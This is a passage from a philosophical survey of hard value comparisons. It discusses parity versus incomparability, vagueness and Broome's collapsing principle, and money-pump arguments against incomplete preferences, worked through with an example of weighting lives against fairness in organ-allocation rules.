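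Elson argues that this reply overlooks another possible source of vagueness. Even if Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, the line between sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who are not may be blurred. Similarly, a millionaire is definitely rich, but the argument that adding one pound at a time can never make someone rich still crosses a blurred line. This vagueness would also explain the appeal of premise 4, which seems as obvious as the claim that one pound cannot make someone rich. If the line is sharp instead, premise 4 amounts to denying that it exists, and a believer in incomparability has no reason to accept the premise. Elson concludes that the argument cannot persuade the people it was meant for.

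He does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. We know that the argument about money goes wrong because we know that millionaires are rich, but nobody in this debate can similarly take for granted that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Elson's objection seems right to us. Accepting premise 4 means rejecting a line where comparability ends, but anyone who accepts gaps, including Chang, already needs a line at the same place. Somewhere in the series, a small improvement makes a sculptor no longer less creative than Mozart. In the organ example, this happens between 8.14 and 8.15. Saying that comparability also ends there adds no further line. Chang may find it more believable that a small change leads from "worse" to "on a par" than from "worse" to "incomparable", but that is a much weaker reason for parity than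 the chaining argument was supposed to give.

### A difference that favours neither side

An argument by elimination does little to explain what parity is. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) gives a more positive account, based on whether a difference in value is greater than zero and whether it favours one side. If one thing is better, the difference is greater than zero and favours that thing. If two things are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, it is greater than zero but favours neither. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, are delicious in such different ways that the difference in how good they taste is not zero, yet neither tastes better. Chang suggests that two things are on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same "neighborhood" of value overall.

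In an earlier essay she compared such differences to distances. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, whichever city we start from. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance belongs to the pair of cities, and neither city has more of it than the other, whereas goodness is something each option has. If we instead compare something each city has to some degree, such as how far north it is, the difference favours Glasgow. Carlson also considers whether parity might concern the quality of value instead of the amount, but he says this looks more like incomparability if amounts can be compared only when the quality is the same.

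Carlson's own definition uses only the relation "better than". Say that one option borders on being better than another if it is not better, but everything better than it is also better than the other option. (It is also enough if everything worse than the other option is worse than it.) A and B are on a par if neither is better than the other and at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some option is better than one of them and borders on being better than the other.
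- Some option is worse than one of them, and the other borders on being better than it.

The organ rules A and B meet the definition of parity. A rule C that scores 13.5 on lives and 4 on fairness is better than A. It ties with B at 7.8 when the weight is 0.4, and beats B at every higher admissible weight. In the set-of-weights model, C is therefore not better than B, but any rule that is better than C is also better than B. This result is fragile because it depends on letting a tie at one extreme weight stop C from being better than B.

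Carlson concludes that if parity exists, roughly as Chang conceives it, it should be defined this way. He uses the chaining argument to show that options meeting the definition are comparable, but admits that a committed believer in only three relations would reject the argument's first step. The definition makes parity less mysterious, but it cannot convince someone who thinks that options meeting it are incomparable.

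Parity is symmetric, so if one option is on a par with a second, the second is on a par with the first. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity is also not transitive. The improved rule A+, which scores 10.5 and 4, is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A, but A+ is better than A, not on a par with it. Transitivity would even put A on a par with itself, since A is on a par with B and B with A. Sometimes, though, three options are all on a par with one another, as three very different careers might be.

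The relation "not worse than" also stops being transitive. A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A+, but A is worse than A+. Chang also infers from parity that if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one need not be better overall. We can be sure it is better only if it is at least as good in the other respects, and being on a par is not the same as being at least as good.

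### Preferences that a person may have

The philosopher Joshua Gert tried to explain parity through choice. He suggested that calling one option better than another roughly means that it would be a mistake not to choose it. On this view, two options are on a par if it is not a mistake to choose either, and this can remain true when one improves slightly. Gert hoped this would remove the need for a fourth relation.

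Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replies that defining a relation does not eliminate it. Gert also defines "better" in terms of mistakes, and red is still as much a colour as blue if we define every colour by its wavelength. Chang also objects that Gert's definition of parity fits incomparable options, since choosing either of them may not be a mistake.

Gert also proposed giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single one. On his rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. The totals in the organ example provide such ranges:

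| Rule | Lives, fairness | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4 | 6.4 to 8.2 |
| A+ | 10.5, 4 | 6.6 to 8.55 |
| B | 6, 9 | 6.9 to 7.8 |
| D | 8.8, 5.8 | 7.0 to 7.9 |

The ranges of A and B overlap, so neither is better, as we would expect. But the ranges of A and A+ overlap too, so Gert's rule implies that A+ is not better than A, even though it is better at every weight. Chang also points out that an option's range overlaps with itself, so the rule would imply that an option is not exactly as good as itself.

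Chang considers a better rule, which compares the ends of the ranges. One option is better if both ends of its range are at least as high as the other's and the ranges are not identical. Two options are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other. This makes A+ better than A, and puts A on a par with B. She proves that this is the only rule based on ranges that satisfies a few plausible conditions, such as that "better" is transitive and that, when two options are on a par, we can improve either one without making it better than the other.

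But even this rule fails, because the ranges don't show which totals go with which weight. Both ends of D's range are higher than the corresponding ends of B's, so the rule counts D as better than B. At a weight of 0.4, however, B's total is 7.8 and D's is 7.0.

In Chang's own counterexample, apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste, but a mixture of any two might be better than either of its ingredients without being better than the third juice. Ranges cannot represent this, because however they are assigned, there are always two juices such that anything better than both is also better than the third. Adjustable weights would need to apply to at least three values, because with only two, the totals at the two extreme weights settle every comparison.

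In *Value relations* (2008), Rabinowicz keeps Gert's basic idea but replaces the ranges with a set of permissible preference orderings. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. For the organ rules, each admissible weight gives an ordering that a member of the authority may have. A member who gives lives a weight of 0.5 prefers B, one who gives them 0.6 prefers A, and neither is making a mistake, so the two rules are on a par. But every member must prefer A+ to A.

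This approach allows for many more than four relations. A person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. Each of these responses may be permissible or not, and at least one must be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations, the number Andersson and Herlitz report. The first option is better if we are required to prefer it, the options are equally good if we are required to be indifferent, and they are incomparable if the only permissible response is to leave them unranked.

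A and B are not incomparable in this sense, because every admissible weight ranks them, even if only as a tie at 5/9. But this result depends on our assumption that every permissible outlook includes some weight on lives. Raz could reply that a reasonable person need not have such a weight. He could also say that parity, so defined, merely renames his own view, since he already held that we may choose either of two incomparable options. Rabinowicz would need to insist that being allowed to choose an option is different from being allowed to prefer it.

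The permissible-preference reading does not always agree with Chang's. By Rabinowicz's definition, Rule A and a near-copy that scores 9.9 and 4.1 are on a par, because some weights favour one rule and some favour the other. This is easier to accept than the claim that the two rules cannot be compared. But Chang's description of parity doesn't fit them, because they are not very different in quality. Rabinowicz later conceded in *Value Relations Revisited* that several objections apply to his original model, and he tried to meet them by no longer treating preference as a single attitude towards a pair of options.

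### Almost better

Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise. A novelist and a poet might be roughly comparable, although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. He called this relation "rough" and later "imprecise" equality. Chang interprets Parfit as believing in six relations, the precise and rough versions of better, worse and equally good. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she contrasts his view and her own with a "standard view", which holds that a scale of units can measure any definite amount of difference between two things, and that the only relations are better, worse and equally good. Parfit mainly gives up the precise units, while Chang also gives up the limit of three relations.

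Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, criticize Parfit's notion for lacking structure. They credit Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, with improving on it. Hájek and Rabinowicz start from permissible preference orderings and add degrees, so an option that is not better than another can still be more or less close to being better.

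An option is better if all the orderings rank it higher, and almost better if nearly all of them do. Suppose that the weights from 0.4 to 0.7 all count equally. A then beats B on about 48% of the range, and A+ beats B on about 58%. So a small improvement to A can increase the share of weights on which it beats B without making it better than B. A rule that scores 13 on lives and 4 on fairness beats B on about 94% of the range, so we might call it almost better. These percentages depend on counting the weights equally, which the example doesn't require.

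Hájek and Rabinowicz apply the idea to Parfit's puzzle about populations. The puzzle starts with a population of people with excellent lives and moves through a series of apparent improvements to a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, which Parfit found repugnant. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that some of the populations are only almost better than the ones before them.

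This blocks the conclusion because "almost better" is not transitive. Suppose ten jurors rank ten options, best first. The first juror ranks them from 1 to 10, the second from 2 to 10 and then 1, the third from 3 to 10 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Nine of the ten jurors prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on down to option 10. But nine also prefer option 10 to option 1. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare their proposal to Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes form the same kind of cycle. Arrhenius and Stefánsson agree that degrees may help with many paradoxes, but argue that they avoid Parfit's conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

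### Does the difference matter when we choose?

Chang's case for parity is partly practical. She thinks we can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. If Raz is right about careers, many of life's most important choices cannot be justified, whereas justification is at least possible if the careers are on a par.

*Hard Choices* contrasts three ways of choosing between options. When options are equally good, we can rationally "pick" one, perhaps by tossing a coin. When they are incomparable, we can only "plump" for one, which Chang does not count as an exercise of rational agency. When they are on a par, we can choose rationally by committing ourselves to one of them. Chang argues that choices of career or spouse seem to be choices we make as rational agents, so the options are unlikely to be incomparable.

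Chang also criticises Raz's account of how choices between incomparable options can be rational. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, and you want the pear. Raz held that your desire can make it rational to choose the pear, even though it is not one of the reasons that go into the comparison. Chang replies that if the desire was relevant to the comparison, Raz counts it twice, and if it was not, letting it decide replaces the original choice with a different one, in which the pear is better.

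Boot thinks that parity has exactly the same practical consequences as incomparability in Raz's sense:

| | Equally good | Incomparable (Raz) | On a par |
|---|---|---|---|
| May we choose either? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must we choose one in particular? | No | No | No |
| Can it matter which we choose? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must a small improvement decide it? | Yes | No | No |

Chang's best attempt to find a difference between parity and incomparability concerns a series of choices. Suppose you choose B over A+, and then give up B for A. Each choice would be permissible on its own, but you have ended up with A when you could have had A+, which is better. Chang concludes that when options are on a par, what we may choose can depend on what we chose before. This never happens with equally good options, but Boot points out that it does happen with incomparable ones, and Chang acknowledges this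 in a footnote. Chang distinguishes cases in which either option is rationally permissible, subject to earlier choices, from cases in which there is no rational answer. Boot doubts that this distinction matters, since you have to avoid the same sequence of choices in both.

Parfit agreed with Boot, at least about practice. According to Chang, he thought we should treat imprecisely equal options just as we treat incomparable ones, whereas James Griffin thought we should treat roughly equal options as equally good. Chang also notes that parity could be a genuine relation even if it made no practical difference. That seems right, but it means that the permissibility of either option is not enough to support her argument from choice. She also needs her claim that people can create new reasons by committing themselves, and an explanation of why they could not do so when the options are incomparable.

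Neither account identifies a rule that the transplant authority must adopt. Boot thinks any choice will be incompletely justified, because the reasons for the chosen rule do not outweigh those for the other. He finds this less troubling in private life, where a person who chooses music over law may be deciding what kind of person to be. A public body usually has no single will to express, and patients who would have received an organ under the other rule can reasonably ask why the authority did not adopt it.

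## Could it simply be vague which option is better?

Raz and Chang agree that three statements about law and the clarinet are false: that law is the better career, that the clarinet is, and that the two are equally good. John Broome thinks all three are neither true nor false, because "better" is vague and pairs like this one are borderline cases.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others there is no clear answer, even after we count their hairs. A vague adjective can still have a precise comparative. No sharp line separates tall men from the rest, but of any two men, either one is taller or they are the same height. "Balder than", however, seems to be vague, even though linguists often assume, according to Silk's *Comparative Vagueness*, that comparatives are not vague at all. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) compares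 photographs from the late 1920s of Gandhi, whose short, thinning hair covered his scalp fairly evenly, and Churchill, whose hair was longer and thicker but left bare patches. Baldness depends on the number of hairs, their thickness and the area they cover, and the meaning of "bald" doesn't fix how much of one makes up for a lack of another. "Taller than" avoids this problem because height is a single quantity, but goodness usually isn't a single quantity.

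### What happens in the middle?

In his original 1997 argument, Broome holds one option fixed and compares it with a series of gradually improving alternatives. We can do the same by comparing rule B with the earlier chain of organ rules, which all score 4 on fairness but differ on lives. B is better than the rules that score up to about 8.14 on lives and worse than those that score above 13.5. Rule A, which scores 10, is in the middle zone, where B is better on some admissible weights and worse on others.

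If A and B fall in the zone, it may be false that A is better than B and also false that B is better than A. Broome calls this "hard" indeterminacy, and we can call such a pair a true gap. Raz and Chang both believe in true gaps. Alternatively, it may be neither true nor false that A is better, and neither true nor false that B is. Broome calls this "soft" indeterminacy, a kind of vagueness.

Supervaluation, a theory of vagueness, explains how a statement can be neither true nor false. A sharpening of a vague word is an acceptable way to make it precise. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose each admissible weight is a sharpening of "better". The table gives the results for A, B and the improved rule A+.

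| Statement | Weight 0.4 | Weight 5/9 | Weight 0.7 | Verdict with true gaps | Verdict with vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is better than A | Yes | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| A is better than B | No | No | Yes | False | Neither |
| B is better than A | Yes | No | No | False | Neither |
| A and B are equally good | No | Yes | No | False | Neither |
| A is better, B is better, or they are equally good | Yes | Yes | Yes | False | True |

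The three columns of weights are the same on both views, and on both, one rule is better than another if it wins at every admissible weight. The views differ only about what to say when different weights favor different rules, and the totals don't determine which view is right. Amartya Sen used a similar construction to compare social arrangements, with a range of weights for each person's interests. He counted one arrangement as better if it came out ahead under every combination of weights. Broome points out that Sen never said whether "better" is false or merely not true when the weights conflict, and that Sen's account fits vagueness at least as well.

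In the last row, a statement with three parts is true although none of its parts is. This looks odd, but the same happens with a borderline bald man. "He is bald or he is not bald" is true on every sharpening, but neither half is. The row also gives the vagueness view an advantage, because the inference about Taylor's and Kyle's papers holds on every sharpening, whereas a true gap would break it. Vagueness also explains how the small-improvement argument can fail without any single premise being false, since its premises are never all true at the same weight.

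These advantages depend on every sharpening being a complete ranking. Broome admits he cannot prove this by logic alone, though he thinks it plausible. If some sharpenings of "better" leave A and B unranked, as Raz could insist, the statement in the last row is no longer true.

### The collapsing principle

Since the totals fit both views, Broome needs a separate argument against true gaps. He argues that the views cannot be combined into a core of true gaps with a band of vagueness at each end. The bands are appealing because it is hard to believe that a rule suddenly becomes better than B when its score on lives passes 13.5. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which he applies to all comparatives: if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

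A rule in the upper band might score 13.4 on lives. It is false that B is better than this rule, because that is false throughout the core and everywhere above it. But since the rule is in a band of vagueness, it is not false that the rule is better than B. By the collapsing principle, the rule is therefore better than B, so it is not in a band of vagueness. The same reasoning eliminates the lower band. If there are true gaps, they must therefore have perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds such edges unbelievable and concludes that the comparison is vague throughout the middle zone.

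Broome supports the principle with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose the next suburb must be named after the greater of two candidates, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is, the suburb should plainly be named after Exe. He thinks this could not be so plain unless Exe were greater.

In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) defends Broome but takes seriously an objection from Chang and Carlson. We first judged it neither true nor false that Exe is greater. If the collapsing principle is correct, we made a mistake somewhere, perhaps in denying that the statement is false. In that case Exe has no special claim to the suburb. Constantinescu replies that Broome needs only a contradiction, and gets one either way. This saves the proof, but not the reason the example was supposed to give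 us to believe the principle. To restore that reason, Constantinescu turns to Broome's more general version of the principle, on which x is better than y whenever "x is better than y" is more true than "y is better than x".

Someone could accept sharp edges if they think that one social arrangement is better than another only when somebody gains from it and nobody loses. In reply, Broome imagines a piece of good fortune that could go either to someone who already has plenty or to someone it would lift out of poverty. It would surely be better for the poor person to get it. But then we can weigh one person's good against another's, and in some cases it will be vague which weighs more.

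Broome's own view also has a sharp boundary, because the collapsing principle requires "this rule is better than B" to stop being true abruptly at some point in the series. He calls this paradoxical but defends it as the lesser of two evils, since a drop from true to neither true nor false is smaller than a drop from true to false. That may be right, but it makes his objection to true gaps weaker than it seemed.

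### Rhetoric and large countries

Counterexamples to the collapsing principle soon appeared, the first in Carlson's *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). In his example, Alf and Beth are equal in everything that clearly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts, it is indeterminate whether Alf is the better philosopher. Yet the skill certainly doesn't count against him, so it is false that Beth is better. The principle then implies that Alf is better, even though it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. Broome replied that the example assumes a kind of indeterminacy that the principle rules out.

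That reply doesn't work against Elson's argument in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, which requires only an ordinary borderline case. Elson imagines preferring to holiday in a large country, but not caring how large it is. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case, but they are otherwise equally good. It is false that Ireland is better than France and not false that France is better than Ireland, so the collapsing principle implies that France is better. Given Elson's preference, France must then be large. But the same reasoning implies that China is better than France, so France can't be large.

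In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that this is a contradiction, since a borderline large country may be a better destination than one that is clearly not large. But he finds the principle implausible. Suppose that baldness makes a cavalier worse, and that two prospective cavaliers differ only in that one is borderline bald and the other isn't bald. It should be indeterminate whether the one who isn't bald is better, but the principle rules this out.

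Constantinescu responds by limiting the principle to vagueness that belongs to the comparison itself. His test is whether the vagueness remains when we make the plain adjective precise. Suppose Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one, while Dee scores 75 on both. If we decree that anyone with at least 51 on each test is intelligent, Cee and Dee both count as intelligent, but it is still unclear which is more intelligent. In the counterexamples, the vagueness disappears once we decide whether rhetoric counts or whether France is large.

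But it is hard to separate whether something counts from how much it counts. Suppose the admissible weights on rhetorical skill run from zero to some small number. Alf and Beth tie at zero, and Alf is ahead at every other weight. The organ rules give a simpler case. Rule C, which scores 13.5 on lives, ties with B at the lowest weight and beats it at all the others. By supervaluation, it is false that B is better and neither true nor false that C is, which the collapsing principle rules out. This vagueness comes entirely from how lives and fairness weigh against each other, so Constantinescu's restriction does not exclude it.

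In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, his chapter in the collection by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample but still thinks the principle may hold in common cases. A weaker version, which Carlson also discussed, requires only that x be either better than y or equally good. This version is consistent with all the cases above, except perhaps for someone who believes in true gaps. That person thinks a rule on the vague boundary of a gap might be neither better than B nor equally good, and so has no reason to accept the weaker version. Broome sees no independent appeal in it either.

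### Vagueness without the principle

Broome's 2022 case rests on two other considerations. One is that the middle zone seems to have degrees. A rule that scores 12 on lives and 4 on fairness beats B at any weight above 0.45, while rule A needs a weight above 0.56, so the new rule seems closer to being better than B. Vagueness explains this easily, because "better than B" is true of the new rule on more sharpenings. If the zone contains true gaps instead, "better than B" is equally false of every rule in it. However, Hájek and Rabinowicz's "almost better" relation, which counts permissible preference orderings, allows for degrees without vagueness. Broome himself calls the evidence from degrees inconclusive.

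The other consideration involves Sartre's student. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain to stay with his mother. The next day he takes a more dangerous passage, the only one then available. Neither choice seems wrong by itself, but he has ended up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one. Broome argues that we could not show that the student must have done something wrong if these were true gaps, but we can if "better" is vague. On every sharpening, either the safe passage was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous passage. So one of his choices was definitely a mistake, though it may be indeterminate which.

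The organ rules work the same way. Suppose the authority gives up A+ for B, and later gives up B for A. The first choice is a mistake at weights above about 0.53, and the second at weights below about 0.56, so whatever the weight, at least one of them is a mistake.

Chang draws the opposite lesson in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, her chapter in the same collection. Someone might choose interior design over banking, then return to banking once the year-end bonus is no longer available. Chang thinks this can be perfectly rational, because hard choices give people room to change direction, even if they lose something by it. If she is right, the vagueness view wrongly implies that this person made a mistake. Broome's example of the student therefore supports his view only for those who already think the student went wrong. Chang and Broome also disagree less than it seems, because Broome doesn't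 think the student's first choice obliges him to refuse the dangerous passage, and the mistake may have been to stay.

Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* gives a simpler defence of the view. If we remove fifty of a man's hairs, it is vague how much we must thicken the rest to keep him exactly as bald as before, and nobody thinks we need a new relation of baldness to explain that. Suppose Katie is choosing between a trip to see polar bears and a cheaper beach holiday. If the exchange rate between excitement and money is vague, we can explain why neither holiday is clearly better and why a tiny increase in the price of one doesn't settle which is better. Elson concludes that anyone who adds incomparability or parity to this explanation needs to give a reason.

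This seems to us the best argument for the vagueness view, because it doesn't depend on the collapsing principle. It shifts the burden of proof but doesn't rule out true gaps. Andersson's *How It All Relates* (2017) goes further, arguing that one of the three standard relations holds in every hard case, although sometimes we don't know which one and sometimes it is indeterminate which one. Parfit would have disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought imprecision in value was not vagueness in our concepts and would remain if we knew all the facts.

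### Settling the matter by decree

Chang offers the kind of reason Elson asks for. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating that he is. But if we stipulate that banking is a better career than interior design, it remains an open question which is better. Chang calls what remains unresolved "resolutional remainder" and thinks vagueness cannot explain it. On her view, the stipulation fails because the careers are on a par, so it is false that either is better.

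Constantinescu had already answered an earlier version of this argument by appealing to what is at stake. In Britain, chocolate-covered biscuits are subject to value-added tax and cakes are not. In 1991 the customs authorities challenged the classification of Jaffa Cakes, which have features of both. Once the dispute reached court, nobody would have accepted a coin toss, but as Constantinescu points out, the line between cakes and biscuits was still just as vague. Perhaps choosing between careers is like this, and we resist an arbitrary answer only because so much depends on it.

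Chang now offers an example in which very little depends on the answer. A primary school teacher wonders which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, Timmy's or Tommy's. If she simply stipulates that Timmy's is more beautiful, she hasn't settled the question.

This is a good answer to the point about stakes, but a defender of vagueness can question the other half of Chang's contrast. Stipulating that Statham is bald gives the word a more precise sense in which he is bald, but it doesn't make him bald in the ordinary sense. The original question is no more settled than the teacher's, and we may simply have less interest in asking it again. Chang can reply that once we know everything about Statham's hair, we don't think there is anything further to get right, whereas with careers and paintings we think there is. The defender of vagueness then has to say that we are mistaken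 in many of these cases.

The dispute affects what the transplant authority may say about its decision. If "better" is vague, the authority can set the weight on lives at 0.6 and correctly call rule A better in that sense, provided it doesn't present the weight as a discovery. It can also truthfully say that either one rule is better or the two are equally good, but that it isn't settled which. If the rules form a true gap, both claims are false in the ordinary sense of "better", even if adopting A is permissible. Suppose one member sets the weight at 0.6 and calls A better, while another sets it at 0.5 and calls B better. On the vagueness view, each has made "better" precise in an acceptable way. On Raz's view and Chang's, a member who means to report which rule really is better is wrong.

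## How can an agent choose rationally without a complete ranking?

The transplant authority has to adopt some rule, whether there is a true gap in its ranking of the options or it is only vague which is better. Decision theorists have a standard argument that leaving options unranked is dangerous. An agent with gaps in its ranking may accept a series of trades, called a money pump, that leaves it with something worse than it started with, even though no trade goes against its preferences.

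The authority might swap A+ for B and then B for A. This is a small money pump, since it leaves the authority with A instead of the better A+. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), describe a version that can repeat forever. An agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to turn B into the slightly better B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again with ten cents less.

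The authority is free to refuse the second offer and keep B, in which case it has lost nothing. But if it makes both trades, it has given something up and gained nothing in return, so at least one of the trades seems to have been a mistake.

### Which trade was the mistake?

Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that the mistake was the first trade, A+ for B. When the authority later chooses between B and A, it can no longer have A+, and only the options still open should matter, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Neither B nor A is better, so taking A is not irrational. Yet the sequence as a whole is irrational, and he thinks this can happen only if the agent's beliefs or preferences were irrational or it chose wrongly at some particular moment. If its beliefs and preferences were in order, the wrong choice must have been the first trade. He adds that whether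 a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so the first trade was a mistake even if the authority would have kept B.

This leads to a rule of precaution. If X− is a worse version of X, and Y is not better than X−, an agent should not give up X for a choice between X− and Y. An authority that follows this rule keeps A+ and is safe from the two-trade pump. Gustafsson then shows how a trader can exploit the rule. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to four offers in turn, stopping if the agent accepts one. A− is slightly worse than A, A−− is slightly worse than A−, and B− is slightly worse than B.

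| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses, it may end up with | What precaution recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | Either |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Accept |
| 4 | B− | A | Either |

We read the table from the bottom. At the fourth offer, the agent might take B− or keep A, since neither is better. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with B− when it could have had B, so it should accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A−− now and B at the next offer, and again the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with A−−, so it should accept A−. The agent ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. This time it had no choice, because precaution required it to accept the first offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete.

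The obvious objection is that the agent gives up A only because it doesn't trust itself to refuse some bad offers later, even though it could. The standard solution is a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once the authority has given up A+ for B, the policy stops it from taking A. In the series of four offers, an agent that has refused B will not take B−, so it can refuse everything and keep A.

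The drawback of this policy is that an agent's choices depend on its past. Two authorities with the same values could both face a choice between B and A, but one must keep B because it once turned down A+, while the other may take either rule. Gustafsson objects that this lets a sunk cost determine the choice. The policy also requires a reliable memory, since a new board that doesn't know about A+ could choose A and complete the bad sequence without noticing.

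The charge of honouring sunk costs is less damaging here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive acts against her preferences. An authority that keeps B because it turned down A+ never does this, since it uses past choices only to decide between options that its preferences leave open. This still doesn't explain why past choices should count at all.

One answer is that the agent cannot justify making both trades. Gustafsson discusses an example from Rabinowicz in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One favours the first trade and the other favours the second, but both disfavour the sequence. The same is true of the authority's two swaps, since no single weight supports both. Gustafsson replies that the badness of the sequence does not, at any moment, guide the agent away from completing it. That is true if the agent looks only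 at the options in front of it, but an agent that compares whole plans can see at the start that "end with A" is worse than "keep A+" at every weight. It can then rule out that plan and remember having done so. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, likewise argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, though he thinks the link between preferring an option and being permitted to choose it is then subtler than usually assumed.

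Gustafsson also disagrees with Bales and colleagues about whether completeness is too demanding for finite minds. Bales and colleagues argue that our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes and we can't hold preferences over all of them. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when asked. Similarly, an agent would need only a method for ranking any two options it came to compare. This is a good reply to the worry about storage, but it doesn't help someone whose method returns no ranking of law and music.

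### Unbeaten, or best under some weighting?

Avoiding bad sequences of choices doesn't settle what to choose in the first place. If there are only two options, with a gap between them in the ranking, either seems permissible. With three or more, two natural rules can permit different options. One permits any option unless some single alternative beats it at every admissible weight. The other permits an option only if it is best at some admissible weight.

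Consider a compromise between the organ rules, rule E, which scores 7.5 on lives and 6.5 on fairness.

| Weight on lives | A | B | E | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.40 | 7.80 | 6.90 | B |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 7.50 | 7.00 | B |
| 5/9 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.06 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 7.60 | 7.20 | 7.10 | A |
| 0.7 | 8.20 | 6.90 | 7.20 | A |

E is ahead of A at a weight of 0.4 and ahead of B at 0.7, so neither beats E at every weight, and the first rule permits choosing E. But E is not the best of the three at any weight, so the second rule forbids it.

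One argument for E is that no other rule is better at every weight. E also has the smallest worst-case shortfall, at 1.0 points behind the best rule, compared with 1.4 for A and 1.3 for B. But the authority would have to adopt a rule that it would reject on every weighting it considers reasonable. If it may toss a coin between A and B, the average total is also higher than E's at every weight (7.1 against 6.9 at 0.4, and 7.55 against 7.2 at 0.7), so even the more permissive choice rule then excludes E. The case for E therefore depends on whether there is something wrong with deciding by a coin, and patients might well think there is.

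Ryan Doody gives a more everyday example in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. Apple pie is the most delicious dessert and blueberries are the healthiest. Cantaloupe cake is slightly more delicious than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. No two of the desserts can be ranked, yet no reasonable way of weighing health against taste puts the cake first. Doody argues that a list of which pairs are ranked leaves out some of what the person thinks. Here the list shows only that none of the three pairs is ranked, while the set of reasonable weightings shows that the cake never comes first.

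This matters for the philosopher Caspar Hare's "prospectism", the best-known version of the second rule. Hare starts from the incomplete ranking rather than from weights, and considers every way of completing it that keeps the existing preferences. An option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion. Some completions of the bare ranking put E first, so prospectism permits E. Which options count as best under some weighting therefore depends on whether the set contains only the weightings the person finds reasonable or every ranking consistent with her preferences.

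### A coin, two boxes and a dollar

Both rules evaluate a gamble by its average value under each weighting. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a problem that tests this assumption. Suppose you cannot rank A and B, and adding a dollar to either one would not change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which goes into the left box and which into the right. You don't see how the coin lands, but you see a dollar go into the right box. You may take one box.

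| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take left | B | A |

You may surely take the right box, but Hare offers arguments on both sides of whether you must. The dollar is a reason to take the right box, and you know of no reason to take the left one. The choice also closely resembles an easier one, in which a single box contains A or B and you can take it with or without the dollar. You must obviously take the dollar in that case. In both cases, one option gives you an even chance of A or B, and the other gives you the same chances plus a dollar.

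On the other side, suppose you could look inside the boxes. You would find either A and a dollar in one and B in the other, or B and a dollar in one and A in the other. Either way, you would have no preference and would think it permissible to take the left box. Since you already know this, it seems permissible to take the left box without looking. Hare describes the problem as a fork in the road for decision theorists and develops a theory for each branch. Prospectism requires you to take the box with the dollar. Deferentialism, on which you defer to the preferences you would have if you were fully informed, permits either box. Hare leans towards prospectism.

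We can check the case with the organ totals, counting the dollar as 0.1 points. At a weight of 0.4, B is worth 1.4 points more than A, so the right box is worth 1.3 points less than the left if it contains A and 1.5 more if it contains B. At a weight of 0.7, A is worth 1.3 points more than B, so the right box is worth 1.4 points more than the left if it contains A and 1.2 less if it contains B. At every weight, the right box is worth 0.1 points more on average, so both rules for choosing among organ rules would require taking it.

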